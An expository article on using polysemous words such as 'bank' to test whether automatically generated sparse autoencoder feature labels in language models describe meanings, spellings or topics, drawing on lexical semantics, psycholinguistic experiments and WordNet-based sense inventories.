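# Polysemy and word senses as a test of feature labels in language models

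## What does a feature label claim, and why test it with ambiguous words?

A feature label is a short description, such as "financial institutions", of what one component of a language model's internal state responds to. That state is a long list of numbers with no evident meaning. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, use a tool called a sparse autoencoder to break it into thousands of components, called features, and a second language model writes a label for each. People search these labels, build monitoring tools on them and use them to choose which features to alter.

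Words with more than one meaning offer a simple check on a feature's label. The spelling *bank* stays the same in *savings bank* and *river bank* while the meaning changes. If a feature labelled "financial institutions" responds equally to both, it is tracking the spelling rather than the meaning its label names. Ordinary text seldom exposes the difference, because a word usually appears in its most common meaning. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, cite earlier research finding that more than 80% of frequent English words have more than one meaning.

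### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A common word like *bank* is normally a single token. The model looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token and starts its processing of the token with this vector. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, the vector has 768 entries.

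The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, twelve in GPT-2 small. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector that came in, and the running total is known as the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step as

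$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream once attention has added its part but the MLP has not. The numbers at any point along the way are the model's activations.

The starting vector $h_0$ depends only on the token and its position, so at *bank* it contains no information about the neighbouring words. Attention adds that information. In GPT-2, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so "river" can influence the vector at *bank* in "the river bank" but not in "the bank of the river".

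### Neurons and superposition

A neuron is one of these numbers, usually one inside an MLP. Interpreting a model one neuron at a time mostly fails, because a neuron can respond to several seemingly unrelated things. This is called polysemanticity. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. It also mentions a neuron in an image model that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Neuroscientists usually call this tendency mixed selectivity, according to *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022).

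The best-known explanation is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) explored in small networks. A space with $d$ dimensions can hold only $d$ directions at exact right angles to one another, but far more that are nearly at right angles. A network can therefore give each of $m$ concepts its own direction, even when $m$ is much larger than $d$, with only a little interference as long as few concepts are present at once. Each neuron then contributes to many of those directions, so it responds to many concepts.

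Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, as Barez and colleagues stress, and polysemanticity can arise without it. Bricken and colleagues give a small example in which a single on/off neuron helps predict which of four equally likely tokens comes next. If the neuron fires for one token, the average prediction loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3$, about 0.8. If it fires for two, the loss falls to $\ln 2$, about 0.7. Training therefore pushes the neuron to respond to two tokens, even though nothing is in superposition.

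### Polysemy and polysemanticity

Ambiguous words can make a neuron look polysemantic too, and two similar terms are easy to confuse here. A word is polysemous if it has several related senses, like the mouth of a person and the mouth of a river. (Linguists would call a river *bank* and a money *bank* homonyms, since their meanings are unrelated, but interpretability papers tend to use "polysemous" for both.) Polysemanticity is a property of parts of a model, not of words. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, separate the terms in a footnote, then suggest in the main text that polysemous words may naturally produce polysemantic activations.

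The confusion comes partly from the similar names and partly from the fact that one observation can fit two descriptions. For example, a neuron that fires on *bank* in both meanings is usually counted as polysemantic because it covers two unrelated concepts, finance and riversides. Superposition is the usual explanation. Ait Hou and Hwa object that the neuron may be detecting just one thing, the word form, before the model has disambiguated it.

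Whether a neuron that responds to *bank* in both its senses is polysemantic depends on what counts as a concept. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that is identifiable across contexts and need not match any human category. Their example is the financial institution, which is the same concept whatever word refers to it. But the spelling *bank* also seems to meet their definition. If so, the neuron represents one concept when we count spellings and more than one when we count meanings, and calling it "polysemantic" doesn't specify which was counted.

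The neuron that responds to both citations and Korean text is polysemantic even though no ambiguous word is involved. A model could also handle an ambiguous word such as "bank" without any polysemantic component, if it had a separate component for each meaning and each responded only to that meaning.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

If concepts lie along directions that cut across neurons, a useful tool should look for directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on the activations from one location in a model. It learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a very large stock. In the notation of Minegishi and colleagues, an encoder turns the activation vector $x$ into a list of feature activations $f$, and a decoder turns $f$ back into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

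$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ are what the SAE learns. Entry $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ on this token, and column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that feature's direction. Training minimises the loss

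$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the feature activations multiplied by a constant $\lambda$, and it penalizes having many features active at once.

An invented example shows the trade. Let the activation vector have three entries and the SAE four features, with these directions:

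- $(1, 0, 0)$ for text about money
- $(0, 1, 0)$ for the spelling *bank*
- $(0, 0, 1)$ for something irrelevant
- $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$ for *bank* in its financial sense

At the last word of "savings bank", the model's vector is $x = (3, 4, 0.2)$. Suppose $b_{\text{dec}}$ is zero and the encoder takes the dot product of $x$ with each direction, which gives 3, 4, 0.2 and 5. It then adds offsets of −4, −4, −4 and 0. After ReLU, $f = (0, 0, 0, 5)$. The decoder returns $5 \times (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (3, 4, 0)$, so the squared error is $0.2^2 = 0.04$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the loss is $0.04 + 2.5 = 2.54$. The alternative $f = (3, 4, 0.2, 0)$ reconstructs $x$ exactly, but its loss is $0.5 \times 7.2 = 3.6$, so using one combined feature gives a lower loss than using three separate ones.

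The SAE's loss doesn't measure meaning, so training keeps whatever directions reconstruct the activations with few active at once. If the SAE's dictionary lacked the fourth direction, it would have to represent the same savings bank as a topic plus a spelling. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition of "feature", in which its activity should both predict a concept and causally affect how the model expresses it. Training an SAE doesn't guarantee that its directions meet either condition.

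Real SAEs are much larger. In *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, Bloom (2024) trained one for the input to each of the model's twelve layers. Each expands 768 numbers into 24,576 features, and at layer 8 about 65 of those are active on an average token. Later designs enforce sparsity in other ways, such as by keeping only the $k$ largest entries of $f$. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compares seven variants. The features in all of these SAEs have index numbers but no names.

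### How a feature gets its label

A second procedure labels the features. Software runs text through the model and the SAE and records where each feature is most active. It then prompts another language model to describe what the strongest examples have in common. That description becomes the label, which is shown in a public browser such as Neuronpedia. Neuronpedia has more than 50 million features and other vectors, and users can search them by label text.

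Versions of the procedure differ in what the labelling model receives. Bricken and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude examples from the whole range of a feature's activation, weak as well as strong. Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, introduced a method on Neuronpedia that adds the output tokens the feature makes most likely. There it uses 24 tokens of text around each activation peak and the top ten output tokens. In one case, the older method produced a mixture of locations, political words and code, while the new one produced only "cities". Lin acknowledges that automatic labelling still fails in many cases.

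Labels are also cheap. EleutherAI, a research group, estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features with an open model would cost $1,300, or less than a tenth of a cent each, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods. At that volume, nobody reads most labels before they are released, yet some are put to serious use. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026), two analysts at Barclays, describe a monitor they built that reads the activations of GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B before an AI agent calls a tool. They labelled a small number of the monitor's features in the same way, and they list human-readable labels among its advantages for audits.

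A feature label can be wrong because of the examples it is inferred from, and Bloom warns that the most strongly activating passages can be very misleading. Bricken and colleagues studied a feature for Arabic script. When the feature was barely active, 25% of the tokens were Arabic script, compared with 98% when its activation was above 5. A label inferred only from the strongest activations would not have described most of the weakest ones.

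Ait Hou and Hwa's results show that a label can be entirely wrong. They examined a GPT-2 feature that Neuronpedia had labelled "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale". It fired on 47.5% of their inputs and responded about equally to both senses of 232 ambiguous words, including *foot*, *church* and *cell*. They conclude that the feature encodes lexical form, but that goes too far, since a feature active on nearly half of all inputs can hardly identify any particular spelling.

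### Three readings of one label

Even a label that fits its examples leaves open what the feature detects. "Financial institutions" could describe a feature that detects a word form, the letters *b-a-n-k* whatever they mean. It could describe one that detects a sense, the institution that keeps deposits and makes loans. Or the feature could detect a topic, so that it is active throughout any passage about finance. The readings agree on most of the text that a labelling model is likely to receive. They disagree on a few well-chosen passages:

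| Test passage | Word form | Sense | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| "She opened an account at the savings bank" | active | active | active |
| "They tied the boat up at the river bank" | active | silent | silent |
| "The lender turned down her application" | silent | active | active |
| "He fell behind on the mortgage, and the interest kept growing" | silent | silent | active |

The first passage, the kind that produced the label, cannot distinguish the three readings. The river bank passage distinguishes the word-form reading from the topic and sense readings. The mortgage passage, which mentions no institution, can tell topic and sense apart. A river bank mentioned in the middle of a financial report can too, because a topic feature should stay active there and a sense feature should not.

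A feature could respond to *bank* only when it means the institution, and to no other word. It would pass the river test but stay inactive on *lender*, so "financial institutions" would be too broad a label for it, even though it distinguishes the senses of *bank*. A full test of the label therefore has to change the sense while keeping the spelling fixed, and also change the word while keeping the sense fixed. Real features respond by degrees, so in practice "active" and "inactive" refer to a large difference in strength.

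All three kinds occur in practice. Bricken and colleagues found features that fire on every instance of a single token, features for a token in a particular context, and features for a context. In one of their SAEs, more than a hundred features responded mainly to the word *the*, each in a different context. When they trained SAEs with more features on the same model, single-token features tended to split into several context-specific ones. The correct interpretation of a label may therefore depend on the size of the SAE as well as on the model. However, their model had only one layer, and the mix may be different in larger models.

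One GPT-2 small feature on Neuronpedia is labelled "mentions of financial institutions or banks". The output tokens it promotes most are *bank*, *banks* and *Bank*, followed by other forms of the same word. It belongs to the SAE at layer 0, and Bloom notes that the activations there are just the embeddings, the starting vectors from before any attention. Surrounding words therefore can't affect the feature, so it must respond identically to *bank* in *savings bank* and *river bank* when the word is in the same position. This is enough to show, without an experiment, that the label is false as a statement about meaning.

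Eight layers later, the model has had more opportunity to use context. Another feature on Neuronpedia, labelled "words related to financial institutions, especially banks", promotes tokens including *rupt*, *rolled* and *notes*, which complete *bankrupt*, *bankrolled* and *banknotes*. The feature seems to respond to the spelling *bank*, but this evidence is not conclusive, since all three words concern money and would be unlikely in a passage about a riverbank.

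Two features from Gemma 2, a family of open Google models from 2024, have nearly the same label but opposite effects on the output. Neuronpedia describes one as "words and phrases related to banking and financial institutions", and this feature makes *banking*, *bankers* and the Italian *Banca* more likely. The other, labeled "references to financial institutions or banks", makes *bank* and its Russian, Persian and French equivalents less likely. These equivalents refer to the institution and never to a riverside, so the second feature's effect on the output follows the financial sense across three alphabets. But the feature could still activate in response to a spelling rather than a meaning. Output tokens show how a feature affects the next word, so finding out what activates it requires testing it on sentences that use *bank* in each sense.

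## When does a word have two meanings rather than one?

*Bank* is an easy word to test a feature with because everyone agrees that a lender and a riverside are different things. Most words are harder. *Chicken*, for example, can refer to a bird or its meat, and linguists, philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether these are two meanings or one. A feature that responds to both uses is failing to separate meanings if there are two, but working as it should if there is only one.

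### Kinds of ambiguity

Homonymy is a kind of ambiguity in which unrelated meanings share a word form by accident, like the *bark* of a tree and the *bark* of a dog. Linguists usually count these as two words with the same spelling, and dictionary editors give them separate entries.

The senses of a polysemous word are related. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Word Meaning* gives the example of *run*, which can describe what an athlete, a river, wet paint or a computer program does. In irregular polysemy, the link between senses is peculiar to one word. The hole in a needle is its *eye*, and a *drone* is a male bee or an aircraft, but no rule of English would let a learner predict either use. Regular polysemy follows a pattern that holds across many words. The names of animals also serve for their meat (*chicken*, *rabbit*, *lamb*), and the names of containers serve for their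 contents, so one can break a bottle or drink one. A speaker who hears that people eat an unfamiliar animal can immediately use its name for the meat. The pattern has exceptions, such as *cow*, which people rarely use for beef.

A word can also have a single meaning that leaves something open. LibreTexts' *Lexical ambiguity*, a textbook chapter, contrasts *case*, which can mean a container or a legal proceeding, with *cousin* and *kick*. *Cousin* leaves the person's sex open and *kick* leaves open which foot. The chapter uses the term indeterminacy; many linguists say vagueness or generality. (*Vague* is also the usual term for words with blurred boundaries, such as *tall*.)

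In *I don't believe in word senses*, first published in 1997, Kilgarriff (2008) uses the linguist Alan Cruse's terms to say that context "selects" one of two meanings of *bank* but only "modulates" the single meaning of *bike*. Oiling a bike involves its moving parts and drying it off involves its frame and saddle, but *bike* means the same thing both times.

Many words fall between these clear cases. Haber and Poesio (2021), in *Patterns of Lexical Ambiguity in Contextualised Language Models*, asked people how similar in meaning two uses of a word were. For polysemous words, the ratings fell along a continuum between identical meaning and homonymy.

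Psychologists usually credit the claim that over 80% of common English words are ambiguous to Rodd, Gaskell and Marslen-Wilson's *Making Sense of Semantic Ambiguity* (2002). The figure includes polysemous words, which are far more common than homonyms such as *bank*. Any such count depends on how finely a dictionary divides its entries. In his doctoral thesis, *Polysemy* (1992), Kilgarriff coined the name "Bank Model" for treating polysemy as if it were homonymy. He rejects the model, arguing that words generally do not have a finite number of discrete meanings that an ideal dictionary could list.

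### Three tests, and where they disagree

Linguists have devised several tests to tell whether a word is ambiguous or just general. One test uses the word once with two phrases that require different readings. "The bank approved our mortgage and floods every spring" sounds like a joke, an effect linguists call zeugma and take as a sign that *bank* has two meanings. "My cousins became a monk and a nun" sounds normal, which suggests that *cousin* has one meaning that covers both sexes.

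Another test uses ellipsis, the omission of repeated words. Kilgarriff's example is "Mary arrived with a pike and so did Agnes". Both women may have brought a fish, or both a medieval weapon, but the sentence can't mean that one brought a fish and the other a weapon. In "Tom raised his hand and so did Dick", one man may have raised his left hand and the other his right. So *pike* is ambiguous, with separate meanings for the fish and the weapon, while *hand* has one general meaning that covers both left and right hands.

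A word also has two meanings if the same sentence containing it can be both true and false of the same thing at the same time. "The feather is light" is true of a dark brown feather's weight and false of its colour, so *light* must have two meanings. The difference between male and female cousins can't make "she is my cousin and she is not my cousin" true, so it doesn't show that *cousin* has two meanings.

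The tests agree on *pike* and *cousin*, but not on words like *book*. "The book is heavy and well argued" sounds fine, although *heavy* describes the physical object and *well argued* describes the text. By the conjunction test, *book* therefore has one meaning. But suppose three copies of *Middlemarch* are on a table. "There are three books on the table" is true if we count objects and false if we count works of literature. By the test of whether a sentence can be both true and false of the same situation, *book* has two meanings.

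Philosophers call the "heavy and well argued" construction copredication. The survey *Polysemy and Philosophy* (Liu, 2025) discusses it alongside an argument by Noam Chomsky against externalist semantics, the view that words get their meaning by referring to things in the world. No ordinary object seems to be both a lump of paper and an abstract text. Yet the sentence is true and uses *book* only once, so Chomsky doubts that the word refers to any such object. One reply is that *book* refers to a complex thing with a physical side and an informational side. On that account, the word has one meaning, and the counting example shows only that there are two ways to count such things.

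Even a single test can give different results for the same pair of readings. Kilgarriff takes the sentence "The newspaper costs 25p and sacked all its staff" from the linguist Geoffrey Nunberg. It is odd because a copy has a price and a company has staff. "The newspaper costs 25p and supports the government" is much less odd, though "newspaper" again refers to both the copy and the organisation.

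Kilgarriff gives three reasons why the tests fail where they are most needed. First, "Mary ate, and John, the apple" is unacceptable because of its syntax, so it can't show whether *eat* has two meanings. Second, a hearer has to interpret a sentence before judging it, so nobody can tell whether the oddness comes from the mental dictionary or from general reasoning about newspapers. Third, the judgments are unstable. People may disagree about whether "Ellen bought some beans, and so did Harry" can mean that Ellen bought plants and Harry bought food, and one person may answer differently for another sentence about beans. An investigator who tries hard enough can often find a context in which the crossed reading works.

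### How many senses does a word have?

The simplest theory is that speakers memorise a list of senses for each word. It suits irregular polysemy, because someone who knows about eyes and needles still has to learn that the hole in a needle is called an *eye*. Devitt (2021), in *Semantic Polysemy and Psycholinguistics*, is sympathetic to part of this theory, holding that polysemy is typically semantic (a matter of the meanings words conventionally have) rather than pragmatic (a matter of what hearers work out from the situation). The list theory is less convincing for regular polysemy. It would need separate entries for every edible animal and its meat, although speakers can extend the pattern to animals they have never heard of anyone eating. It is also unclear where a list would end. If *newspaper* needs one entry for the copy and another for the company, it may need more for the newsroom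 and the website.

Charles Ruhl defended the opposite view, monosemy, on which nearly every apparent case of polysemy is a single abstract meaning that context fills in. He reasoned that because readers need context to tell a word's supposed senses apart, the distinguishing information must already be in the context, and listing it under the word as well counts it twice. This works well for *bike*, but a core meaning broad enough to cover everything that *runs* would be something like "continues or moves along". That doesn't explain why an American politician *runs* for office while a British one usually *stands*, which speakers have to learn separately.

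In James Pustejovsky's theory of the generative lexicon, speakers generate senses as they need them. A noun's entry records what the thing is, what it consists of, what it is for and how it comes about. The entry for *novel* includes the fact that people read and write novels. The verb *begin* requires an activity, and a novel isn't one, so in "she began the novel" the hearer takes an activity from the noun's entry and understands that she began reading or writing it. One entry for each word is enough to produce both interpretations. The theory's main strength is that it explains how people understand new combinations, though usage is less orderly than its rules.

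*Handbag* is a good example of a word whose uses go beyond its dictionary definition. A learner's dictionary gives it one sense, a small bag in which women carry money and personal things. Kilgarriff went through its 715 occurrences, including related forms, in the British National Corpus, a large collection of British texts, and found a couple of dozen that stretched the definition or fell outside it. Some treated the handbag as a weapon, an association due largely to Margaret Thatcher, and a football manager described a scuffle between players as "handbags at 10 paces". A briefcase would make an equally good weapon, but "briefcases at ten paces" doesn't mean the same thing. The connotation belongs to the word *handbag*, so a rule based on facts about bags cannot generate it.

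Kilgarriff draws the more radical conclusion from such cases that word senses don't exist apart from someone's purpose. On this view, the basic facts are the individual uses of a word. A lexicographer gathers examples, sorts them into clusters of similar uses, and writes a definition for each cluster. A cluster gets its own entry if the use is frequent enough and a reader couldn't easily predict it from the others. Dictionaries for different readers set those thresholds differently, and Kilgarriff found that even competing learners' dictionaries divide the same words in different places. Hanks (2000) expressed similar doubts in *Do Word Meanings Exist?* after more than thirty years of writing and editing definitions.

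This scepticism applies much more strongly to *handbag* than to *bank*. Kilgarriff accepts that a word is ambiguous when its uses fall into two entirely distinct clusters, as happens with homonyms. The purpose of the person sorting the uses matters most where the clusters overlap.

### What response times show

Psychologists have looked for evidence in how quickly people recognise words. In a lexical decision task, participants see or hear an item and decide as quickly as they can whether it is a real word. Several early studies found that people recognised ambiguous words faster. Rodd, Gaskell and Marslen-Wilson (2000), in *The Advantages and Disadvantages of Semantic Ambiguity*, suspected that these studies had mixed up homonymy and polysemy. They checked the words from three of the studies against a dictionary. The ambiguous words had more senses than the comparison words in all three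 studies, but they had more unrelated meanings in only one.

Rodd and colleagues then varied the two separately, with four groups of words:

| | Few senses | Many senses |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more unrelated meanings | *pupil* | *slip* |
| One meaning | *cage* | *mask* |

The researchers counted separate dictionary entries as unrelated meanings, and counted senses in the same dictionary and in WordNet, a database of English word senses. They matched the groups of words for frequency, familiarity and other properties that affect recognition. In the first experiment, 25 people read 128 words mixed with invented ones like *brane*. The participants were faster and more accurate on words with many senses. They were slower on words with unrelated meanings, but that difference was not statistically significant.

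The second experiment used 92 spoken words and 26 students. This time both effects were significant, and students responded faster to words with many senses and slower to words with unrelated meanings. The differences are small. In the reading experiment, all four group averages were between 550 and 610 milliseconds. An earlier paper by the same team, *Semantic Competition and the Ambiguity Disadvantage* (1999), had already found the slowing with written words. Their 2002 article, the one researchers usually cite, reports both effects.

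Rodd and colleagues offered an explanation in *For Better or Worse* (2001), using a small simulated network with 100 units for spelling and 200 for meaning. Given a spelling, the network repeatedly updated its meaning units until they reached a stable pattern. The starting points that lead to a stable pattern are called its basin. A homonym had two unrelated meaning patterns for one spelling, so its two basins competed. Among networks that reached a correct meaning more than 90% of the time, unambiguous words settled between 11% and 41% faster than homonyms.

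The effect of related senses was harder to reproduce. When the researchers represented senses as random changes to a core pattern, the network responded more slowly to words with related senses, whereas people respond faster. They argued that real senses vary in a more orderly way. For example, *twist* involves pain in some contexts and not in others, but it never means something that has legs. When the senses varied in this way, they all lay within a single basin, which became wider and easier to reach. The simulation shows that one mechanism could produce both effects, but it doesn't show that human memory uses that mechanism.

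Klein and Murphy (2001) found a different result with a task that, unlike recognising a word, requires people to choose one of its senses. They asked people whether short phrases were meaningful. A participant might see "daily paper" and then either "liberal paper", where *paper* keeps its sense, or "wrapping paper", where it changes. People did worse when the sense changed, by about as much for polysemous words as for homonyms. Klein and Murphy concluded that people store related senses separately, much as they store the meanings of *bank*.

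Ekaterini Klepousniotou's experiments suggest the opposite, at least for closely related senses. In Klepousniotou and Baum's *Disambiguating the Ambiguity Advantage Effect in Word Recognition*, polysemous words had an advantage in word recognition and homonyms did not. In *Sustained meaning activation for polysemous but not homonymous words*, MacGregor, Bouwsema and Klepousniotou measured the brain's electrical response to a word shown 750 milliseconds after an ambiguous one. Both senses of a polysemous word still had a measurable effect on that response, but neither meaning of a homonym did. The researchers took this as evidence that the brain represents the two kinds of word differently.

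Some of the disagreement may come from which words the studies tested. The material and newspaper senses of *paper* are further apart than the animal and meat senses of *rabbit*. When Klepousniotou and others repeated the phrase task in 2008 with words sorted by how much their senses overlapped, context mattered less for the words with the greatest overlap. *The Truth About Chickens and Bats*, which examined whether people avoid ambiguous descriptions of pictures, also found evidence for both accounts. Regular pairs, such as *chicken* the animal and *chicken* the meat, seemed to share a core meaning, while irregular pairs looked more like separately memorised senses.

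*Connecting the research fields of lexical ambiguity* (2015) reports the reverse of Klepousniotou and Baum's pattern, with an advantage for metaphorical senses and a disadvantage for metonymic ones, which rest on association, as when a container's name stands for its contents. Researchers also disagree about the cause of the slowing. Maciejewski and Klepousniotou (2020) contrast the idea that meanings compete with the proposal that people simply take longer to choose a response. Trott and Bergen (2023) found that their two experiments best fitted a compromise in which people have distinct senses within a continuous space of meaning.

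Together, the experiments give good reason to treat homonyms differently from words with closely related senses. They don't settle how people store words whose senses are more loosely related, such as *paper*. Devitt doubted that this kind of work could show whether polysemy is semantic or pragmatic, and these results don't show which it is.

### What to expect of a feature

Homonyms are the strictest test of a feature label. If a feature responds about equally to both meanings of *bark*, then "tree bark" and "sounds dogs make" are both wrong labels for it. No useful broader meaning includes both, whichever theory of polysemy is right.

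With regular polysemy, one feature may respond to both senses of a word and still match its label. A feature that responds to *chicken* as a bird and as meat fits the label "chickens", but not "poultry dishes". However, it could just be tracking the spelling. If it represents the shared meaning, it should also respond to *hen* and *drumstick*, and respond much more weakly when *chicken* means a coward.

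It is less clear whether a word has one meaning or two when its polysemy is irregular. The mouth of a river and the mouth of a person are both openings, and a single feature for the two might represent that idea. If so, it should also respond to the *entrance* of a cave. But a model could also reasonably have separate features for anatomy and geography. The evidence is too mixed to show that either arrangement is correct, and it comes from people rather than language models.

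*Cousin* has a single sense that covers both men and women, so a feature's response to both is not evidence against the label "cousins". If the feature responded only in passages about women, the label would be too broad.

Finding separate features for a word doesn't show that it has separate senses, because a sparse autoencoder may not group uses the way a lexicographer would. Bricken and colleagues found many features for *the*, but nobody thinks the word has that many meanings.

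These differences matter when researchers count errors over many words. The words that Ait Hou and Hwa tested include *church*, which can mean a building or an organisation. A feature that responds to both senses is much less suspicious than one that responds to both kinds of *bark*. *Bank* has both related and unrelated senses. In "The bank on the corner cut its interest rates", the word refers to both a building and a company, and the sentence sounds natural. A feature labelled "financial institutions" can respond to both of these senses without contradicting its label, but it should not respond to the riverside sense. A test that took pairs of senses from a dictionary without checking how they were related would count responding to the building and responding to the riverside as the same error.

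## Who decides which senses a word has, and how is telling them apart scored?

Most tests of word meaning in English use senses that lexicographers chose for WordNet, a database that psychologists and linguists at Princeton University began in 1985. A fixed list of word senses is called a sense inventory, and word sense disambiguation (WSD) is the task of choosing which listed sense a word has in context. A researcher who tests a feature on two senses of *bank* usually relies on an inventory and on example sentences that someone has already labeled by sense, so mistakes in either carry over into the test.

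### The structure of WordNet

WordNet (Miller, 1995) is built from synsets, which are sets of synonyms that each express one concept. A word form with several senses belongs to several synsets. Most synsets also have a gloss, a short definition sometimes with example sentences. In 1995 the database had more than 118,000 word forms, and about 17% of its words had more than one sense. Psychologists quote a figure of over 80% for common words. WordNet's figure is lower because it also contains tens of thousands of rarer words and compounds, such as *sugar maple*, that have only one sense.

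The noun *bank* has ten senses in WordNet 3.0, the version behind the standard WSD tests. They appear here in WordNet's order, with some glosses shortened:

| | Synonyms in the synset | Gloss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | sloping land, especially beside a body of water |
| 2 | depository financial institution, banking concern, banking company | a financial institution that accepts deposits and lends money |
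| 3 | none | a long ridge or pile |
| 4 | none | an arrangement of similar objects in a row or in tiers |
| 5 | none | a supply or stock held in reserve |
| 6 | none | the funds of a gambling house or dealer |
| 7 | cant, camber | a slope in the turn of a road, higher on the outside |
| 8 | savings bank, coin bank, money box | a container for keeping money at home |
| 9 | bank building | a building where the business of banking takes place |
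| 10 | none | a flight manoeuvre in which the aircraft tips sideways |

Nothing in the numbering distinguishes unrelated senses, such as 1 and 2, from closely related ones, such as 2 and 9.

WordNet also links each noun synset to a more general one, its hypernym. The chains of hypernyms for the first two senses of *bank* meet only at the very top:

- riverside → slope → geological formation → object → physical entity → entity
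- lender → financial institution → institution → organization → social group → group → abstraction → entity

Researchers use positions in this hierarchy to measure how similar two senses are. Wu and Palmer, in *Verb Semantics and Lexical Selection*, proposed the best-known formula in 1994 while working on the translation of English verbs into Chinese:

$$\mathrm{sim}(c_1, c_2) = \frac{2N_3}{N_1 + N_2 + 2N_3}$$

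Let $c_3$ be the most specific concept above both $c_1$ and $c_2$. Then $N_1$ and $N_2$ are the distances from the two concepts up to $c_3$, and $N_3$ is the distance from $c_3$ to the top, counted in nodes. *Semantic Similarity in a Taxonomy* (2011) restates the measure using each concept's depth $d$ in the hierarchy:

$$\mathrm{sim}(c_1, c_2) = \frac{2\,d(c_3)}{d(c_1) + d(c_2)}$$

If *entity* has depth 1, the riverside has depth 6 and the lender has depth 8. Their similarity is therefore

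$$\frac{2 \times 1}{6 + 8} = \frac{1}{7} \approx 0.14$$

For comparison, the lender's similarity to *financial institution*, one step above it, is 14/15, or about 0.93. Scores are comparable only if they are calculated by counting depth the same way. *Ontology-Based Quality Evaluation of Value Generalization Hierarchies for Data Anonymization* (2015) counts the links between concepts rather than the concepts, which puts *entity* at depth 0 and lowers the similarity of the riverside and the lender to 0.

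The measure doesn't separate homonyms from related senses. In WordNet, a company is a kind of group, and so an abstraction, while a building is a physical object. The company and building senses of *bank* therefore share only the category *entity*, as the lender and riverside senses do, and score no higher. Using low scores to pick unrelated pairs would therefore also select this related pair.

### Collections of labelled examples

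Testing a system with a sense inventory requires example sentences. The oldest large collection is SemCor, a set of passages from the Brown Corpus of American texts with the content words linked by hand to WordNet senses. In 1995, Miller thought it was still too small to represent the different senses of polysemous words. It has 226,036 labelled words, and developers still train WSD systems on it.

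Many of those labels are doubtful. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) had two language models, GPT-5.5 and the open Gemma 4 31B, relabel all of SemCor. Each model disagreed with the original label on more than a fifth of the words, and on about 30% of the verbs. A disagreement is not necessarily an error, but the researchers retrained three older WSD systems on GPT-5.5's labels and changed nothing else. All three scored 2.4 to 3.4 points higher on tests that people had labelled years earlier, so on balance the new labels were better.

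Each item in the Word-in-Context dataset (WiC) has two sentences containing the same noun or verb, and the task is to decide whether the word has the same meaning in both, without naming either sense. One pair contains "stream of consciousness" and "two streams of development run through American history", and the correct answer is that the meanings differ. Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, who introduced the dataset in *WiC* (2018), took the sentences from the usage examples in WordNet, Wiktionary and VerbNet, a database of verbs. They labelled the pairs automatically, rather than by hand, according to whether the two examples illustrate the same entry.

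*Word Usage Similarity Estimation with Sentence Representations and Automatic Substitutes* (2019) reports that version 0.1 of WiC has 7,618 training pairs, 702 development pairs and 1,366 test pairs, and that WiC is coarser than WordNet because its makers left out pairs of very similar senses. Minegishi and colleagues later built their test of sparse autoencoders on WiC.

CoarseWSD-20, described in *Analysis and Evaluation of Language Models for Word Sense Disambiguation* (2020), covers far fewer words in more depth. It has twenty nouns, including *bank*, *java*, *mole* and *spring*, each with two to five clearly different senses (*bank* has two). Its makers chose the senses word by word, instead of sorting every word into the same few broad classes. The sentences come from Wikipedia, with an average of 1,160 for training and 510 for testing per noun. Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues (2026), in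 *WiC is Not WSD*, count 33,566 sentences and 53 senses in all.

OntoNotes, a large collection of annotated news and other text, starts from WordNet's senses and merges them into groups. WordNet 2.1 has 22 senses for the verb *drive*. One OntoNotes group combines seven of them, all to do with operating or travelling in a vehicle. Another contains "drive a nail", "drive back the invaders" and "he drives me mad", because each involves forcing something into a position or state. If a feature responded to "drive a nail" but not to "he drives me mad", the OntoNotes labels would not record that distinction.

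For *OntoNotes* (Hovy, Marcus and colleagues, 2006), linguists drafted a set of senses for a word, and two people used it to label 50 sentences. If the two agreed on fewer than 90%, the linguists revised the set and tried again. The team planned to cover the 700 most frequent verbs and 1,100 frequent nouns in its first 300,000 words of English news.

### How often people agree

OntoNotes required 90% agreement, so the figure shows that linguists can find sense groupings on which people agree that often, not that people naturally agree on coarse senses 90% of the time. Annotators can also agree on the wrong sense, and Yu, Wu and Hovy (2008) used a WSD system to search OntoNotes for words where this had happened.

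Philippov and colleagues asked three professional lexicographers to independently label 363 words in context with WordNet's fine-grained senses. All three chose the same sense for only 35.5% of the words, and no two agreed on more than 59%. The researchers then merged WordNet's senses into broader ones, using groups they had developed for a learner's dictionary, and rescored the same choices. Three-way agreement rose to 63.1%.

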